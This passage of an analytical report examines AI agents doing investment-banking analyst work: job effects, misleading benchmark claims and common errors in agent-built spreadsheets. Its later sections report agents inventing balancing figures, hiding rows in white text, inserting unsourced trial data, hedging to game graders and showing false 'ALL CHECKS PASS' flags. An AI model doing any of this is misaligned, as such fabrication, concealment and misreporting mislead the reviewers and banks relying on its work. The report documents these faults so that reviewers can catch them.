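Even if the agent did its share instantly and without mistakes, the bank would still need four of its ten analysts to do the same amount of work, because the agent can't help with 200 of the hours. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the agent can speed up 60% of the hours. If it could speed up only 29%, as the survey of more experienced analysts would suggest, the total hours would fall by about 19%, and all ten analysts would still be busy if the workload grew by 24%.

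The history of bank tellers supports both sides of the debate about whether automating tasks eliminates jobs. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) reports that as cash machines spread, the number of tellers in a typical American bank branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004. But branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened over 40% more of them in cities, partly because of deregulation. Total teller employment rose slightly between 1980 and 2010, and tellers spent more of their time selling other services. The number of tellers has fallen a lot since then, as customers have moved to online and phone banking.

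Demand for an analyst's work probably varies by type of employer. Lau and colleagues report that bankers expected agents to free up time for work that brings in more deals. That could well be true of a single bank that takes business from its rivals, but it's less convincing for the whole industry, because the number of companies worth selling doesn't depend much on how quickly someone can build an LBO model. If every bank sends out twice as many pitchbooks, they may all be busier without earning more in fees. Equity research has more room to grow, since many small companies have few or no analysts following them, and cheaper research could make covering them worthwhile.

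### What banks have done so far

Much of the evidence about bank jobs comes from executives' forecasts. In January 2025, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that technology chiefs at large banks expected to cut an average of 3% of their workforce over the next three to five years, or as many as 200,000 jobs. That May, JPMorgan told investors that staff numbers in some of its operations would fall by at least 10% over five years. Both forecasts are mainly about people who process accounts and payments, not those who value companies.

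The adviser's figure that Fortune reported, a cut of up to two-thirds, applies to junior analyst classes, and a class is one year's intake. If a bank normally has two classes of 100 analysts and cuts the new one to 33, it has 133 analysts instead of 200, a fall of a third. The agent in the example above saves enough time for that. If the bank makes the same cut the following year, it is left with 66 analysts, a fall of two-thirds. The agent doesn't save nearly enough time for that, and even a perfect agent could eliminate only six of the ten jobs in the example.

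Banks have also started to give agents operational roles. BNY has agents it calls "digital employees", with their own logins and human managers. Lau and colleagues cite a CNBC report from February 2026 that Goldman Sachs was using Claude to automate accounting and compliance roles. Agents may do well in such roles because much of the work follows written rules and somebody can check the result against a record. Success there would not be good evidence that they can make judgments such as choosing a discount rate.

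*Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential, Not Its Performance* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reported a December 2025 survey of about 1,000 executives worldwide. About 21% said their organisation had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% said it had made large cuts because of AI it had put to work. The survey covered many industries, and executives may prefer to blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. Still, it suggests that job-loss announcements are often weak evidence of what agents can do.

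Companies can misjudge systems they have already installed, too. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated voice system, which it said had reduced calls. The staff union said calls were increasing. The bank reversed the decision in August and admitted its assessment had been wrong.

Measured effects on employment are smaller and harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records to follow workers in occupations with different exposure to AI. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The researchers compared workers within the same companies, so the result isn't explained by some companies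 doing badly. But the decline is relative, so it doesn't mean that 13% of young people's jobs disappeared. The exposed occupations also include software development, where hiring had boomed during the pandemic and might have fallen anyway.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) combines surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants and financial advisers, with official records of their pay and hours. By the end of 2024, AI chatbots had not noticeably changed either one, and the researchers could rule out average effects of more than 1%. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because an employer can make no changes to its existing staff but hire fewer graduates, which would affect the youngest workers long before it showed up in an average.

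Neither study isolates junior bankers, and both used data from before agents could build a decent workbook. For banks in 2026, the evidence is mostly journalism, and the reports by Crosman and Davies conflict. Even a clear fall in junior hiring would be hard to attribute to AI, because banks have always hired fewer analysts when there are fewer deals. A better test would compare teams in the same bank that adopted agents at different times, to see whether the early adopters hired fewer juniors for the same number of deals. Until someone does this, we can't tell from hiring figures whether agents have replaced analysts or are about to.

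### Fewer juniors now and fewer seniors later

Adams's main worry is that a bank that hires fewer juniors may run short of senior people ten years later. GAUGE's results give this some support, because senior analysts passed many more of the judgement checks than juniors did. Some of that gap may exist because weaker analysts leave the profession, but much of the rest presumably comes from learning on the job. If analysts learn judgement by building models and having a senior colleague criticise them in detail, those who only review an agent's models may not learn it as well.

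One reply is that a moderate cut in junior hiring needn't cause a shortage of people to promote, because banks train far more juniors than they keep. Many analysts leave after two or three years, often for private equity firms. Suppose a bank hires 100 analysts a year and eventually promotes 20 of them. If it hired only 50, it could still promote 20 by keeping 40%. If it hired 33, it would have to keep 61%. That would leave it little choice about whom to promote and little protection if a rival hired several of them away, so a cut of two-thirds could easily cause a shortage.

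It's also doubtful how much juniors learn from some of their current work. Aligning logos on a slide, for example, doesn't make them better judges of companies. If agents did this work and the bank used the time to take juniors to client meetings, a smaller class might get better training than the larger one did. But the bank would have to choose to spend that time on training rather than save it by cutting jobs. Some juniors might also have to build models by hand for practice, even when an agent could do it faster.

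Competition between banks makes such choices less likely. Training is expensive, and much of the benefit goes to whichever firm employs the analyst later. A bank can therefore train fewer analysts and plan to hire experienced ones from its rivals. This works for one bank, but if they all do it, there will be too few experienced analysts to hire.

Nobody can have measured a shortage yet, because the analysts banks decline to hire in 2026 would not have become senior bankers until the mid-2030s. By then, agents may be able to do much of the senior work as well. In January 2026, the best banking score in Vidgen and colleagues' original study was 27.3%. By September, according to Mercor, the best agent was completing 71.3% of the banking tasks, although in a different harness. If agents' judgement improves at a similar pace, banks may never need the people they didn't train. If it doesn't, banks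 that made deep cuts will compete with each other for a small number of experienced analysts.

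## How the results are overstated and understated

FrontierFinance (Krumdick et al.) ends with an ethics statement that warns its results may be misread as evidence that language models can replace financial professionals, and stresses the continued need for human oversight. People do misread the results this way, but they also understate how well the agents did. The paper's own abstract says human experts are more likely than agents to produce client-ready work. The closest measure in the results is whether graders thought each workbook was worth repairing, and they thought so for eight out of ten of GPT-5.4's workbooks and nine out of ten of the professionals'.

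### From a score to a bigger claim

Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analysts* ranks models on 100 banking questions with source documents attached. Its list of common questions includes whether AI will replace investment banking analysts, and the answer begins with the best model's average score, 73.2% of the rubric criteria. Mercor then says that AI can't yet do precise financial modelling reliably, but a reader who sees that score under that question could easily conclude that AI does about three-quarters of the job.

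A model can meet most of a task's criteria without producing a usable answer. In Mercor's sample task, the model has to work out ten figures for the online retailer Coupang, ending with its WACC, and the rubric has ten criteria. If the model gets beta wrong, the cost of equity and the WACC will be wrong too, but the other seven figures can still be right. If the criteria are weighted equally, the model could then score 70% without producing a usable discount rate. The 73.2% is only the average share of criteria that the best model met on 100 self-contained questions.

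Mercor also presents an automated judge's grades as the work of experts. On its page about banking agents, Mercor says the leading score of 77.1% comes from "tasks graded by experts". But according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, experts write the rubrics and a language model does the grading. This can change the scores a lot, as FrontierFinance's automated judge gave far higher grades than its experts did.

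Mercor's rubrics probably leave a judge less room for error because they require exact figures. Even so, Bennett and colleagues found in July 2026 that the benchmark's first judge gave agents credit for hedging between several answers. Mercor should say that a language model, using rubrics written by bankers, gave Gemini 3.7 Flash its score of 77.1%.

Mistaking an automated judge's scores for expert ratings can also make agents look worse. BankerToolBench's automated judge gave more than 80 points to 16% of GPT-5.4's deliverables, but The Decoder reported that figure as the share bankers had rated a useful starting point. When Lau and colleagues asked bankers whether they would work from the agent's file or start from scratch, the bankers chose the agent's file in 69% of ratings.

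Claims about speed tend to leave out the work that comes after the draft. Krumdick and colleagues write that agents produce complete drafts about 20 times faster than human analysts, which is true of drafts. But the graders thought that two of GPT-5.4's ten workbooks and six of Claude Opus 4.6's would be quicker to rebuild than to repair. Suppose that a rebuild takes 18.3 hours, the professionals' average. The time per workbook is then:

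GPT-5.4: 0.97 + 0.2 × 18.3 = 4.6 hours

Claude Opus 4.6: 0.71 + 0.6 × 18.3 = 11.7 hours

Professionals: 18.3 + 0.1 × 18.3 = 20.1 hours

GPT-5.4's speed advantage falls from about 19 times to just over 4, and Opus 4.6's from about 26 times to 1.7. These figures exclude the time needed to check the workbooks and repair those that need it. A fairer summary is that GPT-5.4 wrote first drafts about 19 times faster than the professionals, but one in five of its drafts wasn't worth repairing.

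### Passing the exam

Candidates for the chartered financial analyst (CFA) qualification must pass three difficult exams. Bloomberg's *CFA Level I Success Drops to 43%* (2025) reported that AI models could ace the third in minutes, and that many in finance fear these models will take their jobs. NYU Stern's *AI Passes Wall Street's Toughest Exam* publicised the research behind such stories.

In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on 980 mock exam questions. Six models passed all three levels, and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on Level II. According to The Decoder's *Reasoning models now ace all three CFA exam levels*, the older GPT-4o had already passed all three.

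An exam pass is weaker evidence about a language model than about a person. Somebody who has mastered the material can usually learn to apply it at work, but a model can pass the exam and still do the work poorly. Of the six models that passed, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-best results and Grok 4 the fourth-best. On BankerToolBench, Grok 4 came eighth out of nine models and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last, with no deliverable over the 80-point threshold.

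The CFA exams are only part of the qualification, even for people. Christopher Wiese, managing director for education at CFA Institute, which runs the exams, points out that charterholders also need work experience and references, and have to reaffirm a code of ethics every year. The research supports only the claim that several models can pass mock versions of the exams.

### A vendor and a trainer test the same tool

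Some of the boldest claims come from companies that compare their own products with people. Christie (2025), in *Shortcut Beats McKinsey & Goldman Analysts 89.1%*, announced that Shortcut, an AI agent for Excel, outperformed first-year analysts from McKinsey and Goldman Sachs. The analysts' managers compared 247 pairs of workbooks without knowing who had made them, and chose Shortcut's in 220.

Shortcut won 220 comparisons and the analysts won 27, which is a win rate of 89.1%. Christie calls this "89.1% accuracy", says that Shortcut delivers eight times the output of an analyst (220 is about eight times 27), and suggests that analysts specialise in the 10.9% of tasks that still need human judgement. None of these claims follows from the win rate. A manager can prefer the better of two workbooks that both contain serious errors, and the number of wins doesn't measure how much work Shortcut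 produces.

The test was also narrow, with all 247 comparisons drawn from five tasks, one of them a personal budget for a high-school student. The analysts had 90 minutes to build a DCF model, while FrontierFinance's professionals took 11 hours on each of theirs. Christie presents the time limits as an advantage for the humans because Shortcut had only a tenth as long, but software can need much less time than a person, so the analysts may still have had far too little.

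Some of the detailed results also can't be right. For data cleaning, Christie gives win rates of 95% for Shortcut and 18% for the analysts, but win rates in a head-to-head comparison can't add up to 113%. At most, the study shows that managers usually preferred Shortcut's workbooks to those of first-year analysts working under tight time limits.

A company that trains analysts reached the opposite verdict on the same product. *Ranking the Best AI Tools for Financial Modeling (2026)*, by Feldman, tested four AI tools on building a three-statement model of Apple. Shortcut came first with 5.9 out of 10, but a weak junior analyst was given 6.4, and Feldman concluded that the best tool is worse than a bad analyst. The 6.4 is a typical mark for such an analyst, not a score for an actual model of Apple.

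The result also depends on the weights of the eight graded items. Shortcut got zero for leaving out the loop between interest and debt, while the weak analyst got six on that item. Feldman admits that people disagree about whether a model should include this loop. If that item were dropped, Shortcut would have beaten the weak analyst by 6.7 to 6.4. If the marks for preparation and speed were dropped instead, it would have lost by 7.1 to 5.3. Feldman's evidence is much stronger for ranking the four tools on this one task than for ranking tools against people.

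### When agents look worse than they are

The most widely repeated negative result is that no agent's work was ready for a client. The ratings came from 21 bankers and covered only two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but TokenFeed's *500 bankers grade AI's work none of it passes* reported that five hundred bankers had reviewed the work of nine AI systems.

The bankers were asked about sending each file to a vice president or managing director, not to a client. Their answers varied a good deal.

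| Bankers' rating | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Sendable as-is | 0% |
| Needs light edits | 13% |
| Needs moderate edits | 19% |
| Needs major rework | 41% |
| Unusable | 27% |

"0% client-ready" is a fair description of these files, because a file that isn't fit for a managing director isn't fit for a client. But it suggests that a human junior would have done better, and Lau and colleagues don't report how bankers would have rated juniors' first drafts, which senior bankers routinely edit, on the same scale. Both models are well out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the ratings with newer ones. An accurate headline would be that 21 bankers found no file from two early-2026 models ready to send to a boss unedited, though about a third of the files needed only light or moderate edits.

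Sometimes a model scores badly because it was blocked from attempting the tasks. *Introducing IB-bench*, by Danial A., tested two models on 33 investment banking tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.5% and GPT-5.2 scored 9.2%. This gap may overstate the difference in ability, because OpenAI's content filters blocked GPT-5.2 from a third of the tasks, mostly ones that involved Excel files, and the benchmark counted each of these as a failure.

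Danial A. published a score for every task, so readers can redo the comparison. The list marks 12 tasks as blocked, one more than the text does. On the other 21, GPT-5.2 earned 8 points and Claude Opus 4.5 earned 7.5. With the benchmark's extra weight for harder tasks, Claude would still lead, but only by 18.5% to 13.5%. The 9.2% is useful to someone choosing a product, since a model that can't open a spreadsheet is a real problem for a bank. But it understates how well GPT-5.2 did on the tasks it was able to attempt, where it roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5.

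The harness can lower a model's score in less obvious ways. In Feldman's test, Microsoft Copilot, which works inside Excel, scored 4.4 with GPT-5, while ChatGPT, which wasn't connected to Excel, scored 2.5 with the newer GPT-5.2. One Mercor page about APEX-Agents' banking tasks lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 66.7% with Mercor's "Loop" harness, and another lists it at 55.7%. Mercor doesn't explain the difference.

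Krumdick and colleagues left better harnesses to future work, so their scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are best read as what those models achieved with basic tools. A better harness might not have helped much, though, since Lau and colleagues found only small differences in quality.

Strict format rules also cause some correct work to be marked wrong. In Mercor's 100-question benchmark, an answer that is right in substance still fails if the model rounds it to the wrong number of decimal places. On Vals AI's Excel Modeling Benchmark, Grok 4.5 scored 38% in template mode, which requires exact matches, but 67% in scratch mode, which gives partial credit. The modes also set different tasks, so format may not explain the whole gap, but the 38% score alone would probably understate Grok 4.5's knowledge of finance. Banks have good reasons to insist on their own formats, but they could address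 rounding errors with clearer instructions, whereas they would need to replace an agent that can't calculate a weighted average cost of capital.

### Old verdicts and new models

In 2025, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's o3 led Vals AI's Finance Agent benchmark with 48.3%, and concluded, reasonably at the time, that the models were ill-suited to fully replace human analysts. When it covered BankerToolBench the following year, it cited the same 48.3% as a similar finding from recent research, although OpenAI had released several newer models by then. Feldman promised to update the ranking of tools every quarter, but in November 2026 it still listed Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

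The best way to see how quickly such results go out of date is to compare old and new models on a benchmark that hasn't changed. Vals AI's archived version of the Excel Modeling Benchmark makes this possible. All of these scores come from the same set of tasks:

| Older and newer model | Overall (%) | Filling in a template (%) | Building from scratch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash → Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.0 → 72.2 | 20.8 → 75.6 | 30.4 → 68.4 |
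| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview → Gemini 4 Argon | 52.6 → 75.2 | 47.2 → 79.6 | 57.7 → 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 → Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 60.2 → 75.7 | 55.2 → 80.9 | 64.8 → 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 → Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.7 → 75.9 | 60.4 → 81.4 | 67.0 → 70.5 |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-6 Astra | 64.5 → 71.7 | 61.8 → 74.8 | 66.8 → 69.1 |

Gemini 3 Flash came out in December 2025, so its successor's 46-point gain took less than a year. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash was the best agent in the first APEX-Agents results from Vidgen and colleagues, scoring 24.0% across banking, consulting and law. That score no longer represents the state of the art, as Gemini 3 Flash has since fallen to 69th of 77 models on Vals AI's list.

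Most of the recent progress is in filling in templates. Claude Opus gained 21 points there between versions 4.7 and 5.5, but only 3.5 points at building a workbook from scratch, which is closer to what a bank would want from an analyst's replacement. Agents may have become much better at following a given structure without becoming much better at designing one. Or the scratch scores may be approaching a ceiling, because the expert's answer includes choices that another competent analyst would have made differently. Scores for human experts in scratch mode would help to settle this. If they also scored about 75%, the leading agents would have little room to improve their scores.

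Comparing results from different versions of a benchmark can exaggerate progress. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2% on APEX-Agents, while the top score in January was 24.0%. Much of that rise is surely real, but Mercor has since revised the tasks and replaced the judge, and Bennett and colleagues say that clearer tasks raised scores overall.

### Who publishes the results

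Nearly everyone who publishes these results has a commercial interest in them. Handshake AI, the company behind BankerToolBench, places professionals with AI developers to help train and evaluate the developers' models. Mercor sells custom evaluations and licenses more than 50,000 ready-made tasks. Both companies benefit when models look promising but still need experts. Mercor uses this in its advertising, telling readers that experienced bankers still bridge the gap between AI's analysis and finished work, and inviting them to find out how Mercor can help.

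AI developers benefit from high scores. Anthropic advertises that Shortcut's accuracy on a benchmark rose from 7.29 to 8.08 out of 10 when its makers switched to Claude Opus 4.6 without changing their prompts. This is good evidence that the new model improved the product, but it doesn't show how either version compares with an analyst. The research that NYU Stern publicised had three co-authors from GoodFin, which offers AI-based wealth management.

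S&P Global, which produced FrontierFinance with its subsidiary Kensho, could gain from either result. It sells data to financial firms and also promotes AI agents that prepare analysis for bankers before client meetings (S&P Global, 2026). A more practical concern is that colleagues of the researchers graded the agents' workbooks, and the volunteers who provided the human baseline may have been colleagues too. Colleagues may be able to guess which result the researchers expect.

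Organisations that train analysts need people to keep studying. Feldman's employer, Wall Street Prep, sells financial modelling courses and advises more than 50 firms on AI tools. Feldman's answer to whether it is still worth learning to build models is "More than ever". CFA Institute, which published the blog post *AI Can Pass the CFA® Exam, But It Cannot Replace Analysts* (2025), depends on people continuing to take its exams.

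A result isn't wrong just because its publisher has a stake in it, and some publishers have made corrections that went against their own interests. When Mercor found that agents were gaining marks by hedging, it removed or withheld the affected scores. Its new judge catches far more hedged answers, but it also wrongly fails 8.0% of the criteria it should pass, compared with 5.3% for the previous judge.

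Disclosure helps readers guess which way a result might lean, but they need the data to check whether it does. Lau and colleagues disclose that Handshake AI funded their work, and they have released the tasks, rubrics and judge, so others can rerun the whole benchmark. Christie's post includes no workbooks or individual votes, so nobody outside the company can check the 89.1% figure. Krumdick and colleagues described their code and data as forthcoming.

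Developers can train their models on published tasks. Vals AI therefore keeps its tasks private, but outsiders then have to trust its grading. Lau and colleagues published one set of tasks and kept a second set private. If a model does much better on the public set, its developer has probably trained it on those tasks.

Small differences in setup can affect results even when the data is open. In one release of Mercor's revised benchmark, *APEX-Agents 1.1* (2026), the harness stops an agent after 100 steps, as in the official rankings. In Mercor's release of the same benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, the default limit is 250. Mercor warns that results from a changed harness may not be comparable with its own.

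### What to report with a score

Anyone who cites a benchmark result as evidence about analysts' jobs should state:

- which model the researchers tested, and when
- which harness and tools it had, any limit on time or steps, and how many tasks failed to run
- whether the percentage counts criteria, whole tasks or preferences, and how many tasks it covers
- who or what graded the work, and how closely an automated judge agreed with experts
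- who the human competitors were, how many took part, and what time and tools they had
- for any claim about speed, how long people spent checking, repairing and rebuilding the work
- what the publisher sells, and whether outsiders can see the tasks, the outputs and the grades

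## How agent-built financial models go wrong

A reviewer who knows which mistakes agents tend to make can look for those first. The most detailed evidence of these mistakes comes from MBABench-2.0, a benchmark of 101 spreadsheet tasks. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 agents on the benchmark and identified what caused their wrong answers.

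### What counts as a pass

Finance specialists wrote all the tasks from scratch. The tasks range from company valuations to loan schedules and retirement plans, and the longest would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. The agent receives a workbook with instructions, assumptions and a list of questions, and a short set of house standards like those a bank gives its staff. It has to build the model and link its answers to the model.

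The rubric has 129 criteria, of which between 105 and 126 apply to any one task. Besides correct answers, they cover whether another person could read, check and reuse the workbook. To pass, a workbook has to get every answer right, and it may break no more than:

- one of the other 11 criteria at the top level of importance, such as using the same sign for costs throughout
- two of the 41 at the next level, such as having no merged cells
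- three of the 52 at the third level, such as putting negative numbers in parentheses
- two of the 24 at the lowest level, such as showing zeros as dashes

The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed 16% of the tasks. Each agent attempted each task once, so the margin of error puts its pass rate between about 10% and 24%.

Agents did much better on the numbers alone. The most accurate agent got every answer right on 59% of the tasks of medium difficulty or above, and on 45% of the hard ones. Since no agent passed more than 16% of all tasks, most of that agent's numerically correct workbooks must have failed on other criteria. Some of those failures may be trivial, because a workbook with perfect numbers fails if it uses minus signs instead of parentheses, centres its text, and has uneven row heights and different zoom levels. An analyst could fix all of these in minutes.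 The accuracy figures are therefore a better guide to whether a bank could trust the numbers, while the pass rate better shows whether it could file the workbook without changes.

The harness affected the pass rate a lot but accuracy only a little. GPT-6 Astra, for example, passed far more tasks in Codex than in ChatGPT. A bank that switches products may get tidier workbooks that are no more accurate.

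Fixed rules check 20 of the criteria, including the answers, and an automated judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, grades the other 109. On 12 workbooks that experts also graded, the judge agreed with them 96.4% of the time but missed 11.1% of the real violations. Missed violations raise the pass rate, so Poeltl and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. But false alarms can lower it, as on BankerToolBench, so the true rate could be higher. If the judge's mistakes are independent, it would wrongly fail nearly 40% of workbooks with the two violations permitted at the second level.

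MBABench-2.0 also has a rubric score, which is even less informative than most because an agent would score around 50% by returning the input workbook unchanged. Many criteria concern structure and format, and the unchanged workbook already meets some of them. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 90.1% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, at its highest reasoning setting, which is only about four-fifths of the way from the unchanged workbook's score to a perfect one.

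Poeltl and colleagues report no human baseline, arguing that a human pass rate would depend too much on the modellers' experience, how long they had and whether anyone reviewed their work first. Those are good reasons to report several human baselines rather than none. The agents' 16% pass rate shows that they usually miss this standard, but without a human baseline we can't tell whether analysts would meet it more often. Even the specialists' own reference solutions might fail, since they may leave out documentation and formatting that the rubric requires.

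### Why the answers were wrong

Poeltl and colleagues examined every workbook with a wrong answer and identified five main causes.

| Cause | Share of wrong workbooks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paid staff a full month's salary twice a month |
| Lack of professional judgement | 28% | Repaid debt only from cash and left an agreed credit line unused |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Left every answer cell blank |
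| Implementation error | 11% | Entered a payroll-tax payment as money received |
| Missing sense check | 2% | Let the share of customers using a product grow past 100% |

"Professional judgement" is narrower here than the financial judgement that GAUGE tests. Every question in MBABench-2.0 has one correct answer, so this category covers failures to follow standard practice that an expert would apply without instructions. In one case, an agent compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it. If the budget were 400 and the company reported 410, including 30 of other operating income, this comparison would show the company 10 ahead of budget when it was 20 behind.

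Stronger and weaker agents went wrong for different reasons. Among the 12 agents that used Claude or GPT models, misreading and poor judgement caused 85% of the wrong workbooks, while implementation errors and delivery failures caused 13%. Among the eight that used Gemini, Grok, Kimi or Qwen, the shares were 52% and 47%. Poeltl and colleagues conclude that stronger agents make far fewer mistakes in building and delivering a workbook, but no fewer in reading the request or applying standard practice.

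Suppose a weaker agent produces 52 workbooks that are wrong because of misreading or poor judgement and 47 that are wrong because of how it built or delivered them. If a stronger agent misreads and misjudges just as often, a split of 85 to 13 implies only about eight mistakes in building or delivery (52 × 13/85). The number of wrong workbooks falls from 99 to 60, but 52 of those 60 contain mistakes about what the model should calculate. The comparison may also understate how often weaker agents misread requests, because a workbook with blank answers presumably counts as a delivery failure even if the agent also misread the request.

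The mistakes that stronger agents still make are harder to see. Anyone who opens the file will notice blank answers, or the #NAME? error that Excel displays when it doesn't recognise something in a formula. But an agent can build an otherwise flawless workbook that counts every employee's full monthly salary twice a month. The cash flow statement uses the same doubled figure, so the balance sheet still balances.

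Some misreadings change the numbers too little to look wrong. One task asked for the Canadian method of compounding interest, and an agent used simple interest. Canadian mortgage interest usually compounds twice a year. On a loan of 1,000,000 at 6%, the first month's interest is 4,939 with that method and 5,000 with simple interest, which is a twelfth of the annual rate.

Reviewers also can't identify the risky workbooks by appearance. Agents handed in complete, tidy files at every level of difficulty, but the files for harder tasks contained more wrong answers. The type of task is a better guide. Most agents were highly accurate on standard calculations such as bond pricing and company comparisons, and all of them got every answer right on one hard logistics exercise with clear rules.

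### A model that runs for 3,653 days

Poeltl and colleagues describe a task in which the agent has to build a daily three-statement model covering ten years, value the company with a monthly DCF, and answer 130 questions. They rate it medium-hard and estimate that it would take a person about nine hours. No single step is difficult, but the three statements have to agree on all 3,653 days, and a mistake on an early day carries through to every later one.

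Some of the mistakes come from mishandling the calendar. The instructions give certain costs as a daily average, although the company incurs them only from Monday to Friday. A cost that averages $100 a day comes to $700 a week, so the model should record $140 for each weekday. An agent that enters $100 per weekday records only $500. The monthly totals also have to come from the daily figures. A cost of $100 incurred every day comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February, but an agent that divides the annual total by 12 will enter $3,041.67 for both.

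Agents can also get the valuation date wrong. The task requires the company's value on 20 July 2027, but Excel's NPV function, which discounts a series of cash flows, gives the value on 31 December 2026. The agent has to move that value forward by 201 days at the discount rate. With a WACC of 8%, this raises it by about 4.3% (1.08^(201/365) = 1.043), from $1,000 million to $1,043 million, for example. If the agent skips this step, the answer still looks reasonable.

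Calculating the WACC is also circular, because it depends on how much of the company's value belongs to shareholders, and the agent needs the WACC to calculate that value. Suppose a company owes 40 and generates 9.12 a year forever, shareholders require a return of 10%, and debt costs 4% after tax. If the agent guesses that the equity is worth 60, the WACC is 7.6% and the company is worth 9.12 / 0.076 = 120, which leaves 80 for shareholders. But equity of 80 implies a WACC of 8.0%, which gives an equity value of 74. Repeating the calculation brings the equity to 75.2, where it stops changing. An agent that stops after the first round overstates the equity by 6%.

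Only one agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Cowork harness, answered all 130 questions correctly. One question asked for the movement in share capital in the cash flow statement, $26.4 million, but seven agents gave the share capital balance, $933.6 million. Because so many agents made the same mistake, the question's wording may be partly to blame, and human modellers might have misread it too. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Excel, built the daily balance sheet incorrectly, so its cash figure was off by about $47 million. In one harness, Kimi K3 built a monthly approximation instead of the daily model.

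Fable 5.1's workbook still failed. The agent had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year horizon, and the model broke when key inputs changed substantially. Those are two top-level violations, and the pass rule allows only one. The house standards had also called for a model that people could extend later. These flaws may not matter to a bank that needs a single valuation by Friday, but if the deal slips by six months, an analyst has to rework the timeline by hand and may introduce errors into a model that had none. Of the 14 agents that used commercial or coding harnesses, 11 hard-coded the timeline.

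Correct workbooks can also be very hard to check. On one hard task, Fable 5.1 got every answer right with nested formulas spread over roughly 150,000 cells. To confirm that such a workbook is correct, a reviewer has to trace the formulas or rebuild part of the model.

### Errors that a quick look would miss

Some workbooks contain the right numbers but no working model. In *MBABench*, Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) report a trading simulation from the original version of the benchmark in which Claude filled more than 1,000 rows with correct values but no formulas. Lau and colleagues found the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6. Its workbooks looked promising at first, but most of the key values were hard-coded.

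In another of their tasks, GPT-5.4 had to model the software company Datadog buying its rival PagerDuty with cash, shares or a mixture. The agent wrote a function for entering Excel formulas but never used it, and did all the calculations in Python. The resulting workbook of hard-coded values scored 22 out of 100.

A live formula can also give the right answer by accident. One agent in the original MBABench had to add up a company's results for the last four quarters. Its formula was off by one quarter, but the quarters were so similar that the total was still right. If every quarter's profit is 50, for example, any four quarters add up to 200. If someone then changes the latest quarter to 30, the total should fall to 180, but a formula that leaves that quarter out will still show 200.

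Sometimes a mistake in one line of a model doesn't change the line that people check. In a merger model, GPT-5.4 added $75 million of cost savings to revenue instead of subtracting them from costs. Suppose the combined company has revenue of $1,000 million and costs of $800 million before the savings. Profit is $275 million either way, so a reviewer who looks only at profit or earnings per share sees nothing wrong. But revenue is overstated by 7.5%, and so is any valuation based on a multiple of sales.

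Pages that each look fine can also contradict each other. One slide deck that Lau and colleagues examined gave a company's annual revenue as $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next.

An agent can force a balance sheet to balance, which makes a usually reassuring sign less reliable. Krumdick and colleagues found that agents often did this with implausible, invented values. If assets come to 1,000 and liabilities and equity to 960, an agent can add 40 of "other liabilities" to make the two sides match. This hides the error that caused the gap without fixing it.

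Krumdick and colleagues also describe a workbook in which the agent needed a data table, an Excel feature that recalculates a model for many combinations of inputs. The agent instead reproduced the results in roughly 88 hidden rows with missing labels and white text. A reader would have to unhide the rows and change the text colour to find out where the numbers came from.

It's unclear whether the agent meant to deceive anyone by hiding how the workbook works. Krumdick and colleagues don't report any reasoning that shows why it hid the rows, and it may only have been tidying the sheet. The invented balancing figures are similar. The request required the balance sheet to balance, and the agent met that requirement without solving the underlying problem.

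A case from Lau and colleagues is more troubling because the agent had acknowledged the problem. While preparing a table of competing drugs, GPT-5.4 noted that it needed a firmer source for one of them so that it wouldn't rely only on memory. It searched for company filings and found nothing, but still put specific clinical trial results in the presentation, even though the request required a source for the data. This shows that the agent recognized it lacked a source, but not that it intended to mislead anyone. In either case, the bank gets a precise, unsupported number in a table where the other numbers may be sound.

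Most of these examples come from AI models released in early 2026, and some of the faults have since become less common. Poeltl and colleagues report that newer agents generally use live formulas and rarely hide rows or use white text. Reviewers should still check for hidden rows and white text, since this is quick, but they are now more likely to find a misread instruction than a hidden row.

### Checks that can't fail

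Nearly every agent in MBABench-2.0 built a sheet of checks, usually with a single flag on the cover or summary page to show whether they had all passed. But the flag was often unreliable. In one workbook, Grok 4.6 used this formula:

IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30, "FAIL") = 0, "OK", "FAIL")

The flag's formula counts the cells that contain "FAIL" and shows "OK" if there are none. If a check is broken, its cell contains an error value such as #VALUE! instead of "FAIL", so the formula ignores it. With 23 checks passed and one broken, the flag still shows "OK". The fix is to count the passes instead and show "OK" only if all 24 checks have passed.

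Poeltl and colleagues found flags that showed "OK" despite broken checks in dozens of workbooks from several agents. A summary by Claude Opus 5 read "ALL CHECKS PASS" while the debt schedule contained #NAME? errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave its flags a fixed colour, so they could never turn red. A false all-clear is worse than no flag, because it gives a busy reviewer a reason to skip the checks.

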